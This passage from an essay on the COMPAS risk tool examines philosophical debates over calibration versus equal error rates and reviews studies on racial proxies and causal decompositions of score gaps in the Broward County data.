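The differences arise because the coins in room A are easier to predict, not because of base rates, which are equal in the two rooms. The ten measures Hedden rejects include predictive parity, one of Northpointe's main measures, as well as ProPublica's.

The coin example also shows that Long's paper is wrong to say that a calibrated tool must have a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate. If the coins with a 0.125 chance of heads had a 0.25 chance instead, room A would have the higher base rate (55 percent) but still the lower false positive rate (33 percent).

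Hedden says only that calibration may be necessary for fairness, and he doubts that it is sufficient. His example does not rule it out, and he finds it plausible because without it the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups. Fairness might also require that a predictor ignore group membership, but this can conflict with calibration. Suppose the coins have no labels, and all we know is that every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B a 0.3 chance. A predictor that ignores the rooms has to give everyone the same score, so its scores will be miscalibrated for at least one room. Hedden would let it use the rooms. By the same reasoning, a risk tool might sometimes have to use race to be fair.

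Other philosophers doubt that fairness always requires calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, observes that we do not think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring is unfair bias, and sees no good reason to judge algorithms differently. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, describe one case in which miscalibration between groups implies unfairness and another in which it does not. If a condition weaker than calibration is enough for fairness, the conflict with equal error rates may disappear. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose such a condition, called Spanning, which every calibrated score meets and which is compatible with equal error rates.

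Hedden's test gives little evidence of unfairness by race in the Broward data, since rearrest rates at each score were similar across races. It gives more reason to suspect unfairness by sex, because high-scoring women reoffended less often than high-scoring men, so a high score probably overstated women's risk relative to men's.

### Whether defendants are like coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, argue that Hedden's example does not apply to tools like COMPAS. You can find a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times. Nobody can release the same defendant a thousand times, so Northpointe had to estimate his risk from what similar people did. Their argument has five premises:

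1. Some probabilities rest only on data about the person concerned, while others rest on data about other people.
2. Hedden's coin labels rest only on data about the person's own coin.
3. COMPAS scores rest on data about other people.
4. This difference matters morally.
5. A criterion that is unnecessary for fairness in general may still be necessary for predictions that rest on data about other people.

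Viganò and colleagues conclude that Hedden has given data scientists no reason to disregard the ten criteria. The fourth premise relies on the principle that we should treat people as individuals. For example, an insurer that sets a driver's premium by how other people his age drive makes him pay for their conduct. They accept that other considerations, such as public safety, can override the principle. Hertweck (2023), in a summary with the same title, does not contest that Hedden's argument is correct but disputes that it matters for most machine learning.

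The fifth premise is logically sound, but another version of Hedden's example avoids the objection. In this version, defendants are randomly assigned to two rooms, and the tool can be any well-calibrated predictor of recidivism, including one built from data on other people. By chance, one room may get more of the clear cases, and the tool will then violate the ten criteria without being unfair to anyone because of their room. Pointing out where the probabilities come from is therefore not enough to defeat Hedden's argument.

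A better objection is that a room has no effect on a person's record, whereas race can affect where people live, which schools they attend and how often the police stop them. Hedden grants this and replies that one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that fairness requires equal error rates. The reply succeeds if the claim covers any two groups, but not if it covers only groups with a history of oppression, because the rooms are not such groups. The coin example therefore proves that a gap in error rates can exist without unfairness, but not that the gap in Broward does.

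### A case for equal error rates

Viganò and colleagues also outline how fairness could require equalized odds, the computer scientists' name for error-rate balance. In their argument, judging people by what others did is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong. Public safety may outweigh it, but perhaps only if the harm of misclassification falls proportionately on different groups, which equalized odds may ensure. They present this only as a plausible possibility.

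Proportionality alone does not settle the dispute, because it does not specify what the harm should be proportionate to. ProPublica measured wrong higher-risk labels as a share of the people who did not reoffend, and that share was much higher for black defendants. Northpointe measured them as a share of the people given the label, which was slightly higher for white defendants.

A defender of equalized odds could answer that fairness should be measured among people who will not reoffend, because they are the ones with a claim to be free. Long agrees for cases where we know who those people are. If the caving organisers know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough but have room for only 120 people, they should hold a lottery that gives each of the 150 the same one-in-five chance of exclusion. But a judge does not know who will reoffend. In Long's view, the judge would have to use different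 cut-offs for different groups to equalize the chances of detention among those who won't, and would therefore detain some people while releasing others who pose the same risk.

Zhang (2022) starts from relational equality, the view that equality is about how people stand towards one another in society, and argues that if courts use pretrial risk scores, they would have to lower the scores of black defendants. On this view, the Broward scores were unfair even if they were perfectly calibrated.

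Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, suggest a compromise that minimises a weighted sum of errors while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small margin of each other. COMPAS would fail this test because its false negative rates for black and white defendants differ by 20 points. But an agency could pass by labelling more white defendants higher risk, without changing any black defendant's label. The rule therefore would not necessarily help the black defendants wrongly labelled higher risk, who were ProPublica's main concern.

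### Hellman on belief and treatment

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman argues that Northpointe and ProPublica measured different kinds of things. Predictive parity helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, while error rates bear on how to treat him. She gives the example of a juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill. With the same belief, the juror should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful award of damages. Since fairness usually concerns action, Hellman considers predictive parity ill suited to measuring it.

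Belief and treatment are harder to separate than this suggests. In Long's example of the miscalibrated score, the judge's false belief leads directly to more needless detention of black defendants. Hellman herself says that an exam that is less accurate for men is unfair to them or not depending on whether it gives them worse or better grades than they deserve. That is close to asking whether the exam is calibrated. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, argues for judging the prediction and the decision separately. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, likewise hold that a predictive model can be unjust apart from the decisions people make with it.

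Hellman's own measure is the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate. She argues that this ratio can express how a decision-maker weighs the two errors. Criminal courts would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person, whereas airport security puts up with many false alarms to avoid missing one terrorist. A court that applied the ten-to-one rule only to white defendants would plainly be discriminating. In Broward the ratios were

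black defendants: 44.9 / 28.0 = 1.60

white defendants: 23.5 / 47.7 = 0.49

The errors look as if someone had decided that missing a reoffender was the worse mistake when assessing black defendants, and a false alarm the worse one when assessing white defendants. The contrast depends partly on the cut-off. If only scores of 8 or more count as higher risk, the figures that Flores and colleagues published give about 0.23 false positives per false negative for black defendants and 0.06 for white defendants. False negatives are then more common for both races, though the black ratio is still more than three times the white one.

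Hellman concedes that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives can mislead, because the ratio also depends on how risk is spread within each group. Hedden's fair predictor, for example, has a ratio of 3 for one group and 1 for the other. Hellman therefore treats a disparity as a reason to investigate, not as unfairness in itself. She thinks officials should check whether biased policing has distorted the data, and whether accurate data reflect an earlier wrong, such as bad schools that led black pupils to leave early. A tool that then counts their lack of education against them is, in her phrase, "compounding injustice". This worry applies directly to COMPAS, which has a subscale for vocational and educational problems.

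She concludes that the Broward ratios justify caution and further inquiry. Hedden can accept that, since he allows that a violated criterion may be some evidence of unfairness. They still disagree about how strong that evidence is. A faultless tool could also produce a large gap, so the ratios tell us little about whether COMPAS has a flaw, but they do show who would be harmed by one.

Aziz Huq, another legal scholar, would ask whether a tool does black people as a whole more good than harm, because victims of violence are often of the same race as the offender. Hellman objects that a benefit to other black people cannot make up for unfair treatment of those the tool scored. She would rather make the tool more accurate by letting race determine which other facts it uses. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among black ones. She would not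 allow a different cut-off for each race.

### Mayson on prediction from an unequal past

Sandra Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, thinks that the search for the right measure overlooks the source of the problem, which is prediction itself. Her argument can be put in four steps:

1. Every prediction assumes that, unless someone intervenes, the future will resemble the past.
2. In the past, police arrested black people more often than white people.
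3. So any accurate method of predicting arrests, whether it is software or a judge's intuition, will predict more of them for black people.
4. So removing inputs that correlate with race, adjusting the outputs or giving up algorithms will either make the predictions worse or just make the disparity harder to see.

Since black defendants in Broward had a higher rearrest rate than white defendants, Mayson would expect any accurate forecast of rearrest to give them higher scores on average. She objects more to what the tool predicts, because the general recidivism score covers minor offences as well as serious ones. She thinks it unacceptable to predict "any arrest" just because arrests are easy to count. She concludes that if no data fairly represent serious crime, the state has no basis for predicting it and cannot use such predictions to justify coercion.

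Where the data are sound, she wants officials to respond to high risk with support instead of restraint whenever possible. If the higher-risk label had brought drug treatment or help with finding work, the 805 black defendants in ProPublica's table who were given that label and did not reoffend would have received help they may not have needed. The reoffenders whom the tool rated low risk would have the stronger complaint, and they made up a larger share of white reoffenders than of black ones. Hellman agrees that responding with support would make unequal error rates less troubling, but expects this to be hard to achieve.

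Mayson explains why an accurate forecast of arrests will differ by race, but not how large the difference has to be. Two tools built from the same arrest records can give different weights to prior arrests or schooling, and one may rely more on those facts as stand-ins for race.

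## Experiments on proxies for race

A model that is not given race can depend on it only through its other inputs, such as age and prior arrests. Researchers have tested for this dependence in the Broward data by removing inputs one at a time and by altering all of them so that they no longer reveal race. These experiments leave little doubt that models without race as an input still give black defendants higher scores on average. It is less clear whether the models use race in the strict sense, by giving prior arrests extra weight because they stand in for race. The answer depends partly on what counts as a proxy.

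### Definitions of proxy use

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) breaks the competing definitions into elements. The main ones are capacity (how accurately a variable can recreate race) and use (whether the variable helps determine the model's output). Capacity alone is weak grounds for an accusation, since almost any two interesting variables are correlated to some degree. Capacity also depends on the population, so a variable might be unrelated to race in Georgia as a whole but closely related to it in Atlanta.

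COMPAS calculates its risk label from its inputs, so the inputs together must predict race at least as well as the label does. By ProPublica's counts, guessing that every defendant with the higher-risk label was black and every other defendant was white would be correct for 59 percent of the black defendants and 65 percent of the white ones. Coin tosses would be correct for half of each group.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, define a model as making proxy use of race if some step in its calculation is both associated with race and able to change the result. Suppose a bank serves two mostly white and two mostly black postcodes. If it lends only in the white postcodes, its postcode test is a proxy for race. If it lends in one white and one black postcode, it makes no proxy use of race, even though postcodes still reveal race. A bank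 could also hide discrimination by approving extra people who have shown little interest in a loan and would probably turn it down. Approval rates might then be equal, but the code would still contain the racial postcode test.

They measure the association between a step P and race Z as

association = 1 − [H(P given Z) + H(Z given P)] / H(P, Z)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 0 if P and race are independent and 1 if each fully determines the other. Influence is the chance that the decision changes when an auditor replaces the step's result with that of a randomly chosen applicant. If half the applicants live in white postcodes and the bank lends only there, the influence of the postcode test is 0.5. An auditor needs the model's code to find such steps, so outsiders cannot apply the method to COMPAS.

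*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) adapts this definition to models that add up weighted inputs. A possible proxy is any sum made by taking a fraction, from zero to one, of each weighted input. Its association is its squared correlation with race, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the whole score. Sums matter because a combination of inputs can have a stronger association with race than any single input does. In a model that predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities, no single input had an association above 0.73 with the communities' racial make-up, but a combination of 58 of the 90 inputs reached 0.85.

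The whole score also counts as one of these sums, so any model whose average scores differ by race contains a proxy of some strength. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting the threshold for association much above 0.05. In ProPublica's counts, the squared correlation between race and the higher-risk label is 0.055. The definition is meant for linear scores rather than labels, but as a rough guide, this figure would put COMPAS slightly above a threshold of 0.05. That would happen even if prior arrests were weighted only by how well they predict rearrest, so this definition of proxy use is much broader than the strict one.

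Association can't show what would happen if someone changed the proxy. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. Their predictor R is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy P to any value leaves the distribution of predictions the same:

Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′

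where "do" means that someone sets the value instead of merely observing it. Suppose P is 1 for a heavily policed neighbourhood and 0 for any other, and that living in a heavily policed one adds two arrests to a person's record X. A model that scores people as w × X never receives the neighbourhood, yet it gives its residents 2w extra points. A model that does receive it can score people as w × (X − 2P), which cancels the effect. Withholding a proxy can therefore preserve the very influence that a designer wants to remove.

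Finding the number 2 is the hard part, because the ordinary difference in arrests between the neighbourhoods would be the wrong figure if race affects both where people live and how often the police arrest them.

### Deleting inputs one at a time

Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, studied 3,247 black and 2,087 white defendants from the Broward data. They kept five inputs: age, sex, charge degree, number of prior offences and length of stay in custody. They calculated how much each input helps predict rearrest and how much it contributes to discrimination.

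Both measures use mutual information, written I, which is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a set of inputs S and the outcome Y,

accuracy = I(Y; S), given race and all the other inputs

discrimination = SI(Y; S, race) × I(S; race) × I(S; race, given Y)

The accuracy measure is the information about rearrest that would be lost without S. The discrimination measure is the product of three quantities: the information about rearrest that S shares with race (SI), the information S gives about race, and the information S gives about race among people with the same outcome. The measure is zero if any of the three is zero.

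An input's contribution depends on which other inputs the model already has. The researchers therefore averaged each input's contribution across every possible combination of the others, using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. The five results add up to the total for all the inputs together, so each can also be read as a share of that total.

| Input | Accuracy (× 100) | Share | Discrimination (× 1,000,000) | Share |
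| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior offences | 3.61 | 46% | 5.05 | 31% |
| Length of stay | 1.83 | 23% | 2.31 | 14% |
| Age | 1.79 | 23% | 6.09 | 37% |
| Sex | 0.42 | 5% | 1.68 | 10% |
| Charge degree | 0.17 | 2% | 1.39 | 8% |

Age and prior offences are the strongest proxies for race. Together they account for about two-thirds of the discrimination and more than two-thirds of the accuracy.

Khodadadian and colleagues then trained a classifier on all five inputs and retrained it leaving out one input at a time. They measured bias as the distance between the distributions of predictions for black and white defendants. Bias was lowest when they left out age or prior offences. Leaving out sex or charge degree hardly affected the prediction error.

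They suggest choosing which inputs to delete by scoring each one on its accuracy minus α times its discrimination, where α is the weight the user gives to discrimination. As α rises from zero, the score for charge degree turns negative first, at about 1,240, followed by sex at 2,480, age at 2,940 and prior offences at about 7,160. A user following this rule would therefore delete three other inputs before prior offences, even though prior offences are the second-strongest proxy for race.

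The study is good evidence that age and criminal record connect race with predicted rearrest in Broward, but poor evidence of strict use. The shared-information term is largest when an input accounts for the whole link between race and rearrest. Race then adds nothing to the prediction beyond that input, so giving the input extra weight as a stand-in for race would not improve a race-blind model's predictions. The data were also coarse, since they put everyone with more than three prior offences in one category and divided age into three bands. ProPublica's error in calculating ages makes those bands less reliable.

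### Rewriting the inputs so that they do not reveal race

Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, kept all the inputs but changed their values. They used age, sex, adult prior offences and three counts of juvenile offences from ProPublica's data. All were associated with race, most clearly prior offences and age. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on these inputs without race. It gave black defendants far more predictions above 50 percent than other defendants, and a logistic regression gave similar results.

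One method finds a value's percentile among people of the same race, then replaces the value with the one at that percentile in the whole population. Suppose a black defendant's five prior offences put him at the 70th percentile among black defendants. If the 70th percentile among all defendants is three, the method changes his five to three. A white defendant with five might be at a higher percentile among white defendants and end up with seven.

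Treating each column separately is not enough, because combinations of columns could still reveal race. Johndrow and Lum therefore work through them in a chain:

1. They adjust age by ranking people within each race.
2. They adjust prior offences by estimating each person's rank among people of the same race and adjusted age.
3. They continue with the juvenile counts and then sex, each time taking account of race and all the columns already adjusted.

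The method needs an extra step for ties, since many people have no prior offences. If 40 percent of a group have none, the method gives each of them a random rank between 0 and 40 percent. A person's prediction then depends partly on the random draw, so Johndrow and Lum average over many rewritten copies of the data, 50 by default.

After the rewriting, the distributions of predicted risk were almost identical across races. Ranking accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.71, compared with the 0.70 Northpointe had reported for COMPAS itself on these defendants. The loss is small because the method largely preserves people's order within each race, and most differences in risk are between people of the same race.

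The effect on errors was larger. These are the results for the random forest when predictions above 50 percent count as higher risk.

| | Black | White | Hispanic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate, original inputs | 24% | 13% | 12% |
| False positive rate, rewritten inputs | 18% | 22% | 19% |
| Positive predictive value, original inputs | 71% | 67% | 66% |
| Positive predictive value, rewritten inputs | 75% | 63% | 65% |
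| Correct predictions, original inputs | 67% | 68% | 67% |
| Correct predictions, rewritten inputs | 67% | 68% | 70% |

With the base rates from ProPublica's two-year file, these figures imply that the original model labelled roughly 40 percent of black defendants and 24 percent of white defendants higher risk, while the new model labelled about 35 percent of each. The gap in false positive rates shrank and changed direction, but the gap in PPV grew from 4 points to 12. Johndrow and Lum published two years before Barenstein found the extra reoffenders, so all the PPVs are probably too high, but the direction of the change should hold.

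A judge who used the new label as a forecast of rearrest would thus underestimate black defendants relative to white ones. Johndrow and Lum accept this because they do not trust rearrest as a measure of crime. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Police are more likely to rearrest black people who reoffend, by an unknown amount.
2. Without adequate evidence that reoffending differs by race, a forecaster should assume that it does not.
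3. So predicted risk should be independent of race.

The second step is the weak one. They compare it to a null hypothesis, but failing to establish a difference does not establish equality. The assumption is easier to defend for drug offences, where surveys and arrests differ sharply, than for violence, where police do not seem to arrest black offenders more readily on average.

The method also raises legal and moral problems, because rewriting a defendant's record requires knowing his race. Two men with identical histories can get different scores because one is black and the other white. Yeom and colleagues note that equalising outcomes this way, without regard to possible justifications, may count as intentional discrimination under American law.

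### Auditing a finished model

Court officials who buy a risk tool usually can't retrain it. In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) therefore change only the model's input data. To test an attribute, they alter the other columns as little as possible until the attribute can no longer be predicted from them, much as Johndrow and Lum do. They define the attribute's indirect influence as the model's accuracy on the original data minus its accuracy on the altered data.

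Adler and colleagues tested their method on artificial data in which column B was always twice column A. A decision tree used only A and classified everything correctly. Scrambling one column at a time showed no influence from B. But when they removed the information about B from the other columns, accuracy fell to 53 percent, because B can be calculated from A. The results would be the same for race in a model that used a perfect proxy for it.

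One of Adler and colleagues' tests used recidivism data from outside Broward County, covering 38,624 prisoners released in 15 states in 1994 and followed for three years. In all three types of model they tried, the most influential inputs were prior arrests, age at release and time served. Sex, alcohol abuse, drug abuse and misconduct in prison mattered least. Criminal record, age and time in custody were also the most informative inputs in Khodadadian and colleagues' study, so their importance is not limited to one Florida county. Adler and colleagues do not discuss any result for race in this test. In a separate test on census data, removing information about race left 92 percent of a decision tree's income predictions unchanged, more than removing any other attribute did.

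Accuracy can mislead in such audits. In Johndrow and Lum's experiment, the share of correct predictions stayed at 67 percent for black defendants and 68 percent for white defendants, even though many more white defendants got the higher-risk label. Auditors who checked only accuracy would have found almost no influence of race. Adler and colleagues' other measure, the share of predictions that change, would work better.

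As Tschantz points out, blanking out an input in a finished model shows how that model uses it, whereas retraining without the input, as Khodadadian and colleagues did, shows what the training method produces in its absence. The retrained model may rely more on other proxies, so retraining can understate how much the old model relied on the deleted input.

### Prior arrests as proxy and as evidence

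Prior arrests differ by race, but they also predict rearrest among people of the same race, which makes them harder to remove than a proxy that only reveals race. In the linear example at the start, the weight on prior arrests is b + cd, where b is what they predict in their own right and cd is what they pick up by standing in for race. Deleting the column removes both parts.

Tschantz mentions training methods that use the sensitive attribute during training but not when classifying people. These methods can remove the second part and leave the first. In the linear example, an analyst would fit the model with race included, which gives prior arrests the weight b, and then score everyone as if they were of the same race. Comparing b with the weight from a model fitted without race would measure strict use directly. Neither of the Broward experiments above made this comparison.

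Defenders of such inputs can cite Tschantz's example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The result is strongly correlated with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is not using it as a proxy for race. Tschantz also cites a stricter rule from Kraemer and colleagues, under which a variable is a proxy only if race is more closely associated with the outcome than the variable is. Prior arrests in Broward would almost certainly not be a proxy under this rule. By ProPublica's counts, race alone provides about 0.01 bits of information about rearrest. Khodadadian and colleagues attribute more than three times as much to prior offences, even after accounting for race and the other inputs.

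Yeom and colleagues would let users exempt an input that has a good justification, and suggest prior convictions as a possible example. A proxy is then acceptable if it disappears once the exempt input is removed and does not reveal race much better than the exempt input does alone. They tested this on their own copy of a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. After they exempted gang membership, no remaining proxy had an association with race above 0.033. But the police presumably decide whom to record as a gang member, so an exemption can hide bias in the exempt input.

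Critics of race-blind models make a similar point about arrests. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) sets out the view of the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, who ask why a variable predicts the outcome. They call it proxy discrimination when the variable is predictive because the protected characteristic affects the outcome, directly or through something the model can't see. For example, women tend to drive more safely than men. An insurer without a direct measure of careful driving might find that part-time work predicts fewer claims, only because more women work part-time. By contrast, a hiring tool that rewards a wide vocabulary may disadvantage religious applicants only because education affects both vocabulary and belief. That could still be unfair, but the tool would not be using vocabulary as a proxy for religion.

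This test gives different answers for the Broward data depending on why people are rearrested. If people with long records get rearrested because they commit more crimes, the record is evidence about their conduct. If they get rearrested because police watch black residents more closely, race affects both the record and the outcome, and the record predicts rearrest partly because it is a proxy for race. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and the second probably matters more for minor offences, where officers have more discretion.

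The law uses different tests for proxies. In the United States, a practice with unequal effects can be lawful if it has sufficient justification. EU law generally allows no such defence when a criterion is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. British courts have interpreted this to mean that the criterion must correspond exactly to the characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so the difference disadvantaged only men. Prior arrests would fail this test, since many white defendants have them too. Under Weerts and colleagues' reading of EU law, a risk score that used prior arrests would more likely count as indirect discrimination, which its users could try to justify.

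Kilbertus and colleagues frame the disagreement as one about the burden of proof. A sceptic treats every causal path from race to the score as suspect unless it runs through a "resolving variable", meaning one that people accept as legitimate. A more lenient observer accepts every path except those through a variable identified as a proxy. Prior arrests could be classed as either a resolving variable or a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that, even after people have agreed on the resolving variables, no criterion calculated only from the joint statistics of race, inputs, predictions and outcomes can always determine whether race affects a prediction through an illegitimate path, because two different causal histories can produce the same statistics. Settling the question for ProPublica's data therefore requires outside evidence about how the police made the arrests.

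## Attempts to establish whether race itself affects the score

Researchers have tested in two ways whether COMPAS scores depend on race after accounting for age and criminal record. Some studies use causal graphs to split the racial gap in scores into parts. Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct part of Northpointe's formula and checked whether the rest of the score varied with race. Most of the causal studies report an effect of race, while the reconstruction suggests little or none, but their numerical results differ less than these conclusions imply.

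### Splitting the gap into three parts

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) starts from a graph of how the variables in the Broward data affect each other. Age and sex are associated with race in the file, but race does not cause them. Juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge are mediators, meaning that race may affect them, for example through policing. All of these variables, and race itself, can affect both the COMPAS prediction and the later record of rearrest. The graph leaves out hidden common causes, so the results hold only if there are none.

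Race and the prediction are then connected in three ways. The **direct effect** runs from race to the prediction without passing through anything else in the graph. The **indirect effect** runs through the criminal record and the charge. The **spurious effect** is the part of the gap that comes from age and sex. To separate them, imagine starting with the white defendants and changing one thing at a time:

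1. Make them non-white, but leave their records as they are. The change in their predictions is the direct effect.
2. Give them the records they would have had as non-white people. The further change is the indirect effect.
3. Replace them with the actual non-white defendants, who differ in age and sex. The last change is the spurious effect.

In symbols, with L for a prediction of reoffending,

direct = Pr(L if non-white, with the record of a white person) − Pr(L if white)

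indirect = Pr(L if non-white) − Pr(L if non-white, with the record of a white person)

spurious = Pr(L if non-white, among non-white defendants) − Pr(L if non-white, among white defendants)

where the first two lines refer to white defendants. The three effects add up to the whole gap.

Nobody can carry out the first two steps, so researchers estimate their results by comparing similar people. They estimate the direct effect as a weighted average of the gaps in predictions between white and non-white defendants with the same age, sex, criminal record and charge.

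### What the causal studies found

Plečko and Bareinboim calculated the three effects for Northpointe's predictions and again for actual rearrests. In percentage points, with 95 percent intervals and with signs arranged so that the parts add up, they found:

| | Northpointe's prediction | Rearrest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct effect | 6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.1 ± 2.6 |
| Indirect effect, through record and charge | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 1.2 |
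| Spurious effect, through age and sex | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 3.2 ± 1.5 |
| Whole gap | 17.5 | 8.2 |

The totals are consistent with ProPublica's two-year file, in which 52 percent of non-white and 35 percent of white defendants had the higher-risk label, while 48 and 39 percent reoffended. About a third of the gap in predictions is a direct effect of race, but race has no direct effect on rearrests. Non-white defendants were thus more likely than similar white defendants to be predicted to reoffend, but no more likely to be rearrested.

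Age accounts for most of the spurious effect. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) analyzes a closely related measure for rearrest and attributes 2.2 of its 2.6 points to age and the other 0.4 to sex.

The comparison of white with non-white defendants probably understates the direct effect for black defendants. The non-white group includes 1,064 people who are neither black nor white. By ProPublica's counts, 27 percent of them had the higher-risk label and 36 percent reoffended, both lower than the rates for white defendants.

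The finding of no direct effect on rearrest may therefore not hold for black defendants alone. *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models* (2024) compares only black and white defendants and estimates the direct effect on rearrest at 4.4 points. The margin of 0.2 points around that figure describes variation across 100 random splits of the data, so it is not a confidence interval for the effect. The analysis sorts past convictions into only two categories, and black defendants tend to have longer records within each, so some of the 4.4 points could come from that difference.

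A race-blind model gains from using the record as a stand-in for race only if race still helps to predict rearrest once the model has the record. Plečko and Bareinboim's estimate suggests that race does not help, while 4.4 points would leave some room for proxy use.

*Mind the Gap* (2024), a follow-up by the same two researchers, again found a direct effect of race on Northpointe's score and none on rearrest. It also examined what happens when a court turns a score into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a company's records imply that a woman has a 49 percent chance of being a successful applicant and a man 51 percent. A rule that hires everyone above 50 percent hires every man and no women, so the cut-off turns a gap of 2 percentage points into one of 100. In the COMPAS data, the cut-off contributed noticeably to all three effects. A small minority of people produced most of the direct effect,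 though the paper does not establish who they are.

Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *Algorithmic Bias in Recidivism Prediction*, used matching instead of a graph. For each of 1,893 black defendants in ProPublica's file on violent reoffending, they looked for white defendants whose other attributes were similar and compared their COMPAS predictions. They matched people in four ways. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs people by propensity score, the estimated chance that someone with those attributes is black. A caliper limits how far apart a pair's scores may be. Mahalanobis matching uses the distance between the attributes themselves, and full matching sorts people into sets that contain both races.

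| Method | Odds ratio, black to white | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbour | 2.08 | 1.26 to 3.46 |
| Nearest neighbour with caliper | 1.29 | 0.83 to 1.99 |
| Mahalanobis with caliper | 1.39 | 0.79 to 2.47 |
| Full matching | 1.87 | 1.21 to 2.89 |

(The intervals follow from the standard errors they report.) Khademi and Honavar prefer full matching, which used the most data and balanced the groups well, and call the result "strong evidence" of racial bias. That is too confident, because although all four estimates lie above 1, two could easily be due to chance. The researchers speculate that the calipers discarded informative people, but all four methods kept every black defendant, and nearest-neighbour matching used more white defendants with the caliper (910) than without it (780).

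They also tested how strongly a hidden variable would have to be related to race to explain the results away. For full matching, it would have to multiply the odds that a given member of a matched pair is the black one by more than 5.5. Few questionnaire answers could predict race that well. But they describe the two caliper estimates as robust too, up to factors of 7.5 and 8, even though neither was statistically significant. The test evidently measures something other than the estimates in the table, so it gives them little support.

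Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, allow for hidden common causes and therefore report each effect as a range. They used an algorithm to find graphs that fit the correlations in the data, then chose one using their own judgement. In that graph, no chain of arrows leads from race to the score, not even through prior offences, so the direct and indirect effects of race are necessarily zero. They estimate the spurious effect of being black rather than any other race on the chance of a score above 5 at between 23.5 and 27.7 percentage points.

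The raw gap in their data is 25.4 points, and having ruled out the other two effects, the researchers could only assign all of it to the third. They acknowledge that a different search algorithm could produce a different graph. Bareinboim co-wrote both this paper and the 2023 one, whose graph lets race affect the score directly and through the record. The method also has trouble detecting effects that certainly exist. Northpointe's own manual lists age as an input, yet the method's interval for the direct effect of being over 30 runs from −23.5 to +0.1 points, which just includes zero.

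### What a direct effect means when race is not an input

If the software does not receive race, any direct effect of race on its output must pass through variables that the graph omits. These could include any of the general score's 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drugs, all of which are missing from the public data.

An invented example shows how these items could produce Plečko and Bareinboim's result. Among defendants of the same age, sex and record, suppose that 40 percent of non-white and 25 percent of white defendants report serious trouble finding work. Suppose also that reporting it raises the chance of the higher-risk label by 40 points. Then the label is more common among the non-white defendants by

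(0.40 − 0.25) × 40 = 6 points

A researcher who lacked the answers about work would see a direct effect of race of 6 points. If the graph included those answers, the same 6 points would count as an indirect effect through employment. Missing answers could also hide an effect, for instance if white defendants reported more drug problems than Black defendants with the same record.

This undermines the legal conclusion in the 2023 paper. Plečko and Bareinboim say that Northpointe's predictions "clearly violate" the doctrine of disparate treatment, which forbids treating people differently because of race. A gap that comes from answers about work would instead fall under disparate impact, where a company can defend a practice by showing that it is necessary. The researchers imagine a court that accepts differences due to age and sex but not criminal record, a choice they say was arbitrary. If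 the court accepted criminal record too, their method would require its effect on predictions to match its effect on rearrests. COMPAS would still fail, since the two effects are 7.7 and 5.1 points.

The missing answers do not fully explain the finding, though. If non-white defendants had more trouble finding work, and this made them more likely to reoffend than their records suggest, the direct effect of race on rearrest should also be positive, but Plečko and Bareinboim estimated it at about zero. Either the answers that differ by race do little to predict rearrest, or other missing factors offset them. In the first case, COMPAS would raise non-white defendants' scores for something that does not make them riskier, which is close to what ProPublica alleged.

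A score that race affects directly could still pass the calibration test of Flores and colleagues, in which black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. In *Mind the Gap*, the indirect effect was smaller for Northpointe's score than for rearrest. A score that gives too little weight to long records would, for that reason alone, underestimate black defendants' risk, and a direct effect could roughly cancel that error on average.

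### Rebuilding the formula from the lowest scores

Rudin and colleagues object to all analyses that explain COMPAS scores using only the inputs in ProPublica's file. If age is correlated with the questionnaire answers missing from the file, such an analysis attributes some of their effect to age. The researchers therefore looked for a way to isolate the effect of age without knowing those answers.

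Northpointe's manual says that the raw score is a sum, and that only age and age at first arrest lower it. Every other input can raise it or leave it unchanged. Now take all the 30-year-olds in the file. The lowest score among them should belong to someone whose first arrest was at 30 and who has no problems on any subscale, so that everything except the two age terms adds nothing. The lowest score at each age therefore shows how the score depends on age. The reasoning needs several assumptions:

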